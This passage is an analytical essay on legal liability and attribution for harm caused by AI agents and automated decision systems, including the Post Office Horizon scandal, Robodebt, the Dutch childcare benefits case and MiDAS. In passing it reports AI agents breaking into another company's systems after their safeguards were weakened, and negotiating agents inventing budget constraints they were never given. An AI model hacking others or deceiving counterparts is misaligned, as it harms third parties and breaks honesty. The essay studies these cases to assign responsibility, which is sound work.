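Several people may share the fault. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to sort out their contributions. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he separates five layers of human choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and care after release. At each layer, a court would ask whose decision was involved, whether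 it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide responsibility. In the tenant's case, the landlord chose to put the agent in charge of the heating during a freeze, and the company may have ignored reports of similar mistakes.

This is a sensible order for an investigation, but Hilbert recognises that it may be hard to enforce. Victims may be unable to separate the companies' contributions or see inside the system, later changes may alter its behaviour, and lawsuits take years. He suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, companies could have to prove they took adequate care. He also points to American law on hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for an entire clean-up if nobody can divide the harm. Either rule would help the tenant a great deal, but Hilbert is proposing changes to the law, so his paper is weak evidence that the present law is enough.

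### What people intended and what they knew

Some laws require proof of a state of mind. Gervais and Nay argue that this is less of an obstacle than it looks, because courts already infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Courts could likewise treat a machine's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the people behind it responsible. Gervais and Nay suggest that judges consider how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged trust, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was.

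Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In 50 trials that put repeated obstacles in the way of AI agents, the agents changed their methods but never their goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints without being told to. Gervais and Nay conclude that companies using such agents will find it harder to claim they were surprised, and that continuing without safeguards in a high-risk setting may be reckless, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The experiments give this some support, but they covered only a few conditions, and Claude Code, an AI programming tool, created them, ran them and did the first evaluation with little human guidance.

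A general warning that agents may lie in negotiations is also far from proof that a particular manager knew her company's agent might hack a competitor. Petrin (2026) finds that corporate liability law can broadly adapt to AI, but that rules based on a specific person's fault, or on knowledge or intent, become harder to apply. America's main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally" gain unauthorised access. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did, the company would have been automatically liable. Because agents did it, Weil thinks Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were careless, which might be difficult.

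Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would partly close this gap. The AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Prosecutors and victims would not have to prove that a developer intended the attack, but they would still need evidence of what it knew and what safeguards were reasonable.

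Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the bill. Congress has not passed it, and it may never become law because President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the tenant or the woman refused benefits.

Strict liability would go further by removing the question of what anyone knew. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* compares AI to a tiger whose owner must pay if it bites a neighbour, however well he trained or guarded it. Weil also favours rules like those for keepers of wild animals. The comparison is a better fit for an agent that can break into hospitals than for one that answers tenants' messages.

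### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes product claims easier to prove. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the tenant would not have to argue about whether a product or a service harmed her. *AI product liability under EU and Canadian laws* supports strict liability here on the grounds that buyers cannot easily see the risks of AI products.

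Under the directive, a court could also order the software company to disclose relevant records if the tenant presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. If the company refused, the court would presume that the software was defective. The court could also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she showed that they were likely but technical complexity made them excessively difficult to prove. The company could try to rebut these presumptions. These rules come much closer to what the deployment condition requires, because a company with poor records will find it harder to defend itself.

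But they would not help the woman refused benefits, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims for any kind of harm for which national law allowed damages. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who suffers a purely financial loss must therefore rely on ordinary national law.

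### From a liable party to a payment

Companies can also use contracts to shift the cost of failure to others. One large AI provider's commercial terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If the landlord had accepted such a term, the tenant could still sue the software company, because she never signed the contract. But the term might let the company recover from the landlord whatever it paid her. The landlord would then bear the cost of faults that it cannot inspect or repair, and the company would have less reason to prevent them. If the tenant sued only the landlord and it had no money, she might win but receive no compensation.

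She also has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack on its systems, but learned whose AI was behind it only when OpenAI came forward. Weil notes that the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were absent in that case. OpenAI had identified itself, had published its decision to weaken the safeguards, and could afford to pay. Few tenants can expect the company they want to sue to identify itself and disclose such a decision.

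Even a tenant with a good case may lose money by bringing it. Suppose she needs an expert to examine the agent's records, at a cost of $15,000 that she cannot recover from the other side. Even if she were certain to win $6,000, suing would leave her $9,000 worse off. With a 50% chance of winning, her loss would have to exceed $30,000 before the claim was worth bringing. In the $900 hotel claim, by contrast, the claimant knows who owes the money and can prove the promise with a copy of the message. Moffatt was in much the same position, since he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and could sue the airline.

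A lawyer could identify both the agency and the software company as possible defendants in the case of the woman refused benefits. But she will recover nothing from either unless she learns of the payroll mix-up and can afford to prove it.

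## What happened when automated results were presumed correct

The woman refused benefits cannot prove that the system confused her with a stranger, because the agency holds the payroll record. If officials or judges presume that the system worked correctly, she loses. Such a presumption determines who has to prove what, and it matters most when only one side can see the evidence. Courts in England and Wales have applied one to computers since 2000, and the prosecutions of Post Office branch managers are its best-documented test. Benefit agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan put a similar burden on claimants without needing a rule of evidence.

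### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office runs most of its branches through subpostmasters, self-employed people who often keep a shop on the same premises. In 1999, it began giving them Horizon, accounting software built by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall, which the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay.

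Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, and Horizon recorded the transfer again each time she pressed the key, for a total of £32,000. She therefore appeared to be £24,000 short. She reported the problem, and Fujitsu found that the same fault had affected dozens of other branches over the previous five years.

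Other faults had no signs that subpostmasters could notice. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. They noted the risk that news of the bug would damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but subpostmasters could not see it, and Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without telling the subpostmaster. Many subpostmasters later said helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble.

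More than 900 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025). The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, so it was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor. In 2010, a judge sent Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey and was eight weeks pregnant, to prison for theft on her son's tenth birthday. The Post Office also used the civil courts. Lee Castleton had rung the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls, but in 2007 a judge ordered him to pay about £26,000 and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

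Horizon processed the great majority of transactions correctly, which made it easy to believe, but a system that is nearly always right can still be poor evidence against the people whose accounts show shortfalls. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches file accounts every month and the software creates a serious false shortfall in one set of accounts in 1,000. That produces 120 false shortfalls a year. If another 60 subpostmasters a year steal enough to cause a similar shortfall, two-thirds of the 180 people under suspicion are innocent. If only one in twenty of the innocent can prove that the software was wrong, a court that presumes it was right will blame the other 114.

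### The 2019 judgment and the 2024 Act

A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, finally got the records examined in *Bates v Post Office* (2019). Mr Justice Fraser heard evidence from both sides' computer experts, who had studied Fujitsu's error log. He found that bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He also found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, the version introduced in 2010 was somewhat better, and the one in use at the time of the trial was much better. The presumption might therefore have been reasonable for Horizon in 2019, but by then the Post Office had relied on the software for twenty years.

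The Post Office settled for £57.75 million shortly before Fraser published the judgment, but legal and funding costs took most of the money. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the claim, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, a sum no single subpostmaster could have matched. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, argues that the software's unreliability would never have come to light without the group claim. That seems right, since earlier defendants had blamed the software without success.

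In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions at once, holding that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to justice. Hundreds of other convicted people had not appealed, and some wanted nothing more to do with the courts. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining qualifying convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual appeals, and Scotland passed its own act.

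The 2024 Act does not cover cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department was still delaying its reviews of those cases in July 2026. The Act also leaves out people convicted on figures from Capture, a simpler program that some branches used in the 1990s. In March 2026, the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the government had agreed to compensate Capture victims.

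According to government figures, more than 9,000 people had received over £1.2 billion in redress by autumn 2025, and payments have continued since. Most recipients were never convicted but had repaid shortfalls or lost their branches or savings. The total is more than twenty times the 2019 settlement, which suggests how little the courts alone had recovered.

### How the presumption entered English law

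Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working before they could rely on a document it produced. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required that there be no reasonable grounds to believe improper use had made the document inaccurate. It also required that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

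In 1997, the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose". Prosecutors were using more computer evidence every year and found the section burdensome. The Commission proposed relying instead on an old common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", which it took to include computers. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect the following year. The Post Office had argued for the repeal, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

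The Commission foresaw that defendants with no knowledge of the machine might struggle to produce evidence of a malfunction, and concluded that "it could therefore take very little for the presumption to be rebutted". Once a defendant showed that the software might have been faulty, the prosecution would have to prove that it was working. On paper this is a modest rule that saves everyone from proving that a speed camera's clock or a bank's cash machine works when nobody seriously doubts it.

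The weakness of presuming that a computer worked correctly is that a defendant needs some evidence to challenge the presumption. A subpostmaster who suspected a bug would have needed the error log, but she was unlikely to ask for it if she didn't know it existed. *Solicitors Journal* reports the barrister Paul Marshall's view that the Commission relied on two false beliefs, that most computer errors are obvious to the user and that most come from what the user typed. The Dalmellington fault roughly fits these beliefs because the subpostmaster saw the screen freeze, but the bug that made accounts appear to balance fits neither.

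### Whether the rule did the damage

The presumption's part in the Post Office scandal is less certain than its critics suggest. *Bentham's Gaze* states that the Post Office relied on it in its prosecutions. But in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the journalist who writes the Post Office Scandal blog says that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

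These accounts are partly compatible. A presumption can affect a trial without anyone mentioning it, because a prosecutor need not call evidence on something the court already takes for granted. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, often to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge, so no court tested the software in their cases. A lawyer who knew that the client would have to produce evidence against Horizon had a strong reason to advise a guilty plea. But no one can say how many would have pleaded not guilty under a different rule.

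Section 69 probably would not have saved them. The Post Office prosecuted people on figures from Capture in the 1990s, when the section was still in force. Courts had made it easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that her shop's tills were working. At Misra's trial, a Fujitsu engineer defended Horizon in person, and the prosecution could have offered the same evidence under section 69. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had not told courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

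Castleton's case was civil, so section 69 would not have applied anyway. The judge relied on the accounts Castleton had signed and held that he had to show they were wrong. The contract and the law on accounts could therefore put the burden of proof on a subpostmaster even without a special rule about computers.

The most important failure was therefore that the Post Office controlled the records that could have proved it wrong and did not hand them over. The presumption that the software worked made this worse, because it gives prosecutors a reason not to look for faults. If they had to prove that the software works, they would have to look for faults, or at least find a witness willing to say there are none.

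### Attempts to change the rule

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of fraud-detection programs, and to exclude what a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed to exclude breathalyser readings, which is harder to justify because a breathalyser calculates its result and a driver cannot check it.

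Peers grew tired of waiting, and Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. She withdrew it on 11 February 2026 after a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but said that the old section would now cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency, and might bring the criminal courts to a standstill. Baroness Kidron drew the opposite conclusion, asking how evidence so common could be allowed to remain above the law.

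Both were right, and Chakrabarti's second amendment took account of both. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have ended the common-law presumption without requiring prosecutors to prove that every telephone worked. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, on 10 March 2026, after Levitt offered to deal with the problem through court procedure rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for subpostmasters for more than fifteen years, thanked the minister but said that this would leave the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

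Arbuthnot also read from a letter in which Levitt compared other countries' rules. In France, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. In Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He observed that criminal courts in those countries still functioned. A summary in a letter is limited evidence of how strictly judges apply such rules, but it weakens the claim that courts cannot function without the presumption.

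*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts in England and Wales, later discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof of correct working in every case. The committee approved some draft changes on compliance with two existing sections on hearsay, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. One of those sections, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information a person gave a machine was accurate, where the machine's statement depends on it. That requirement might catch a typing error but would not catch the bug at Dalmellington, and the section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set.

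Even those changes have not yet become law. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect on 5 October 2026 and left the part on hearsay unchanged. More than six years after Fraser's judgment, a defendant in England still has to produce some evidence that the computer was not working properly before the prosecution has to prove that it was.

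American rule-makers have also hesitated. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a federal rule requiring machine output offered without an expert to meet the standard for expert testimony, unless it came from a simple scientific instrument. In May 2026, the committee revised the draft and postponed its decision for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

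*Bentham's Gaze* has a more practical proposal than either section 69 or the hearsay changes. If computer evidence matters to the case and someone challenges it on reasonable grounds, the party relying on it would first disclose the system's known bugs, audits, security standards and change controls. The court would order a detailed examination only if those records were missing or revealed serious problems. A competent operator already has these records, so disclosing them should cost little. In Misra's case, the error log would have been among the first records disclosed.

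The proposal would still depend on parties disclosing bugs honestly and on somebody being able to understand what they disclosed. Kidron asked the minister how a person could contest a faulty system without proper access to it. A list of bugs only partly answers that question, because a defendant on legal aid would also need an expert to interpret it. But a party would take a greater risk by hiding bugs if it had to certify that it had searched for them than if nobody asked.

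### Robodebt

The basic method of Australia's Robodebt scheme was wrong, so it could fail without any hidden bugs. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly income in tax records, and by 2016 it had automated most of the process. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the income for every fortnight.

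For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her tax record would show A$26,000. Averaging would turn this into A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, including the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing and was entitled to benefits. The agency would then ask her to explain the difference from the income she had reported. If she could not produce payslips, sometimes from five or more years earlier, it would claim she owed money.

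The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. From 2017, an appeals tribunal ruled against such debts in several cases, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the scheme. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when facing a challenge in the Federal Court.

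The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021). It agreed to refund the money and pay another A$112 million to settle the case. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

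### The Dutch childcare benefits

In the Dutch childcare benefits case, software helped choose the suspects, but a harsh reading of the law caused most of the harm. The tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. It selected applications for closer checks using a risk model that learned from past cases. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

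An official looked at the applications the model picked out. A parent who could not document a small part of her own contribution might then have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, but many could not find out what they had allegedly done wrong. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

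In 2014 the authority stopped payments to 232 families because they used the same childcare agency. The national ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017, but the government accepted only in 2019 that it had wronged them. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion altogether.

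This is the only one of the four cases that involved machine learning, but it is weak evidence about how such systems fail. If suspects had been chosen at random, the burden would have fallen less heavily on foreigners, but the parents chosen would still have been told to repay a full year's benefit.

### MiDAS

Michigan went furthest in leaving the decision to software. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a longer period and count her as paid in weeks when she was out of work. Until August 2015, it could also decide that she had committed fraud without any official looking at the case.

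A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS sent each suspect a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the person did not answer within ten days, MiDAS treated the silence as fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and took people's wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

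The agency reviewed the 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own and found that 93% were wrong. MiDAS falsely accused about 40,000 people in total, including those in cases where officials had played some part. The agency refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit, after the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for a breach of their constitutional rights.

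### The four cases side by side

| System | Fault | People harmed | Time until the operator admitted it | What people had to prove | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Bugs created false shortfalls | More than 900 prosecuted, thousands more out of pocket | About 20 years (1999 to 2019) | That the software was wrong, or where the money had gone | More than £1.2 billion by autumn 2025 |
| Robodebt | Yearly income averaged over fortnights | About 433,000 | About 4 years (2015 to 2019) | What they had earned in each fortnight | A$751 million in refunds, A$112 million in a settlement and A$475 million more agreed |
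| Dutch childcare benefits | Biased selection and all-or-nothing repayment | More than 40,000 parents | About 5 years (2014 to 2019) | That every part of the claim was in order | At least €30,000 promised to each parent |
| MiDAS | Crude matching, with silence treated as fraud | About 40,000 | About 4 years (2013 to 2017) | That they had not committed fraud, within ten days | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |

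The numbers are not strictly comparable because each government counted victims differently. The Dutch figure, for instance, includes only parents whom officials have accepted as victims, while the Australian figure includes everyone who received an unlawful demand.

Still, subpostmasters and claimants in all four cases had to disprove a result using records they did not have or had thrown away. Only Horizon's victims faced a legal presumption that the computer was working correctly. The three benefit agencies achieved much the same effect by sending a letter and counting an inadequate reply against the person who received it. Repealing the English presumption would therefore not prevent another Robodebt, since most claimants never reach a court where rules of evidence apply.

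People inside the organisations also knew of problems long before the operators admitted them, but the only people who knew had reasons to keep quiet. This undermines a common defence of the presumption, that faults in a widely used system will soon come to light.

### A fairer test

These cases show that presuming a system correct can be disastrous when its operator controls the evidence and gains from being believed. They can't show how often that happens because, like the AI failures that Raji and colleagues collected, they are known for having failed. Looking only at known failures can make failure seem more common than it is, but systems with clean records may also contain undiscovered faults, as Horizon did for most of its victims' working lives.

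The cases also provide little evidence about modern AI. A clerk could average a year's income on paper, and Horizon was conventional accounting software. A learning system might be harder to defend in court, because it may have no list of known bugs and its behaviour may change with an update. But an operator can often rerun such a system on thousands of test cases overnight, which nobody could do with a clerk. Officials' misconduct makes it even harder to generalise from the cases, since an honest Post Office with the same buggy software might have caught most of the errors within months.

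To test the presumption fairly, auditors should choose systems at random. Suppose a government listed every system that makes or shapes decisions about benefits, taxes, fines and debts, and auditors drew 100 of them. If they found no serious fault in any, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such systems had a serious fault their method could detect. If they found serious faults in ten, the true share would probably lie between 5% and 18%. The list would have to be complete, because an agency worried about a system has a reason to leave it out. The Dutch government now keeps a public register of its algorithms, which could be a starting point.

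Auditors should sample each system's decisions that went against people. As the Post Office example showed, software can be right 99.9% of the time and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Experts would decide each case again from the original documents, without seeing the machine's answer. Michigan's review came closest to this, because officials rechecked the fraud findings whether or not anybody had complained. The experts would need to recheck cases decided by clerks in the same way, or auditors could not tell whether the machine was worse.

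Even with a low error rate, the presumption is justified only if people can show when the system was wrong. To test this, auditors could take people the audit found had been wrongly treated, give their lawyers only what an ordinary claimant or defendant would receive, and count how many could produce enough evidence to make the operator prove that the system had worked correctly. If most could, that would give some support to the Law Commission's belief that very little evidence would be needed. If hardly any could, even a very accurate system would need a rule requiring its operator to disclose its records first.

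The government's worry about delay can also be tested. Ministers of both main parties have predicted that reform would slow the courts, but campaigners expect no slowdown. A few courts could try the two-stage disclosure proposal for a year and record how often defendants challenged computer evidence, what disclosure cost, how long it delayed trials and what it uncovered.

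## Whether harm can be traced to a system and to someone who answers for it

The victims in the Horizon, Robodebt, Dutch and Michigan cases knew which organisation was demanding the money, but they could not find out how its system had reached the figure. By contrast, the victim of an AI agent that acts over the internet can have a detailed record of the damage and not know whose agent caused it.

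How restrictive the deployment condition is depends on how often investigators can trace harm both to a system and to someone who answers for it. If tracing works for most systems, operators can meet the attribution half of the condition by keeping good records. If tracing usually fails, the condition would keep many useful systems out of consequential decisions, and critics could fairly call it a de facto ban.

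### Five steps from the harm to a human choice

Attribution involves up to five steps, and each needs a different record. The last column applies these steps to the case of the woman whose benefit claim the agency's system refused.

| Step | Question | Record needed | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From harm to event | What happened? | A log of inputs, outputs and times | The system counted a stranger's wages as hers |
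| From event to system | Which system did it? | An identifier attached to the action | The agency's benefits system, not the payroll database |
| From system to running copy | Which version was running, with which settings? | Preserved versions and settings | The matching program in use on the day of the refusal |
| From running copy to organisation | Who put it to use, and who built it? | A signed record of who authorised it, and for what | The agency and the software company |
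| From organisation to human choice | Whose decision would have prevented the harm? | Test results, approvals and warnings | The decision to run the matching step without a human check |

A woman who receives a refusal letter from an agency knows who the operator is because the agency's name is on the letter, but only the agency can read the log. A company whose servers are attacked may have excellent logs of its own but be unable to identify the operator.

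An investigator needs to know which running copy of a model was involved, not just the model's name, because thousands of copies may be working for different customers under different instructions. The investigator also needs the old version to have been kept. If the software company has deleted the matching program that refused the woman, nobody can rerun her claim to check the agency's explanation.

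If each of the first four steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, investigators could trace only about 66% of harms to an organisation. In the earlier example of a precaution that cost 40, the operator took proper care only if it expected to pay for more than 80% of the harm it did. To trace that share of harms, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 95% of the time.

A victim often needs to trace the harm only as far as the organisation. She needs to identify the human choice behind it only if she has to prove carelessness. The organisation also needs to identify that choice if it wants to avoid repeating it.

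### Identifiers and signed authority

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues proposed real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that let others know which agent they are dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, adds ways to tie an agent's identity to a person or company legally answerable for it. Tobin South and colleagues (2025) proposed extending the login systems that websites already use, so that an agent could show who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do.

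An agent would prove this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the burst-pipe example, the landlord refused to honour its agent's promise of a hotel refund. A signed record allowing the agent to promise refunds of up to $1,000 would have settled the dispute quickly.

These papers propose designs, but none tested whether identifiers help investigators trace more harm. An operator with something to hide will not use an identifier, so identifiers depend on websites, banks and other agents turning away agents without them, as Weinstock suggested for his digital collars.

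### Two agents and one frozen pipe

Even perfect records leave a problem when two agents contribute to the same harm. Suppose agents from two companies each switch off a piece of heating equipment on a freezing night, and a pipe bursts, causing a loss of 100. Agent A controls the boiler. If agent B controls a backup heater, the pipe freezes only if both agents switch off their equipment. If B instead controls the pump that carries hot water to the pipe, either agent's mistake is enough to freeze it.

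Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In the backup heater case, the harm required both A's mistake and B's, so each is a cause of the whole loss. In the pump case, the pipe would still have frozen if only one of the agents had behaved properly. Neither mistake passes the test, so apparently nobody caused the tenant's loss of 100. Courts often relax the test in such cases because that result is absurd.

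The Shapley value avoids this problem. An agent's Shapley value is the average harm it adds when the agents are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Both mistakes needed | Either mistake enough |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A adds 0, B adds 100 | A adds 100, B adds 0 |
| B, then A | A adds 100, B adds 0 | A adds 0, B adds 100 |
| Average | 50 each | 50 each |

The shares always add up to the full loss, which is useful for dividing a bill. But equal shares don't show how many agents need correcting. With the backup heater, correcting either agent would prevent another burst pipe, but with the pump, the landlord has to correct both.

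Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, count someone as responsible for a harm if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In their example, 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river. If two factories each dump 10 kg, both are responsible, since either could have saved the fish by holding back. If each dumps 20 kg at the same time, neither is responsible, since the other's pollutant would have killed the fish anyway.

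Their remedy is to make the parties act in a known order. If the second factory can see that the first has held back, it can save the fish and is responsible if it doesn't. If the first factory dumps its 20 kg, nobody can save the fish afterwards, but that factory is responsible for the gap itself, because holding back would have ensured that somebody answered for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov compare this to conference reviewing, where a reviewer who fails to review a paper is responsible for the missing review, but the committee chair is responsible if nobody assigned a reviewer. They prove that if everyone acts once, in a fixed order, somebody is responsible at one of these levels.

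This definition helps with the burst pipe because the landlord's position seems much like the chair's. The landlord let two companies' agents control the heating without deciding which agent would prevail in a frost. But the definition does not depend on what people knew or how careful they were, so someone can be responsible under it without deserving blame.

Even when agents decide in a fixed order, there may be no one who could have prevented the harm directly. Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of US states where a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone, whichever went first. Checking a large system for such gaps in advance is hard. Twenty agents with one yes-or-no choice each can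 act in more than a million combinations, and Jiang and Naumov's results make it very unlikely that any shortcut works in general.

### Two attempts to compute responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want every agent system to keep provenance, a record of how each component and each company behind it contributed to an outcome. They define a party's contribution as

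P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's decisions been absent)

Only parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm receive a share. The rest goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or a compensation scheme.

The definition fails in the pump version of the burst pipe. The harm would still be certain if only A or only B had avoided its mistake, so both companies score zero and all responsibility passes to institutions. Two careless companies would escape responsibility because each could blame the other, which is the kind of evasion Hu and colleagues say they want to prevent.

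In their experiments, they addressed a narrower question, whether monitoring programs could tell from the early part of an agent's run that it would fail. They trained the programs on records of agents doing tasks from four benchmarks, including web browsing and command-line work. The monitors did much better than both random guessing and a language model without special training. In the web tasks, one warning sign was a search for the wrong thing. It typically came a quarter of the way through a run, and about half of the runs that showed it later failed.

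That is good evidence for early warning but weak evidence for attribution, since a sign can predict a failure without causing it. Hu and colleagues then blamed the developer of the search component for the wrong searches, because the developer had not limited what the component retrieved. They based this conclusion on their own judgement and did not test it with the monitor.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) comes closer to a complete tracing system. Every message between agents carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, and its intended effect. The system seals the messages in batches, and the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same seal, so none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed.

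After an accident, Audita discards commands that never took effect. For each remaining command, it works out whether the outcome would have changed without it, then reruns the events to check. In the burst-pipe example, each agent would get a grade of 1 if both mistakes were needed and ½ if either alone was enough. The grades measure how involved each agent was, not how much each should pay. Audita then checks separately whether each agent broke a duty people had set down beforehand.

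Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, in three sets of 480 cases with some deliberately planted faults. They measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. The version of Audita that was not given the right answers had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the Shapley value and 0.59 for a language model asked to name a culprit. At least 95% of the failures in the first set had more than one cause, and the proportions in the other two were similar, so naming a single culprit would usually have left out other causes.

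Du and Chen also simulated factory accidents, using patterns from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita graded every case correctly. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed no one, while the language models always blamed someone, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, Audita blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials, but the same forgeries had no effect on the signed record.

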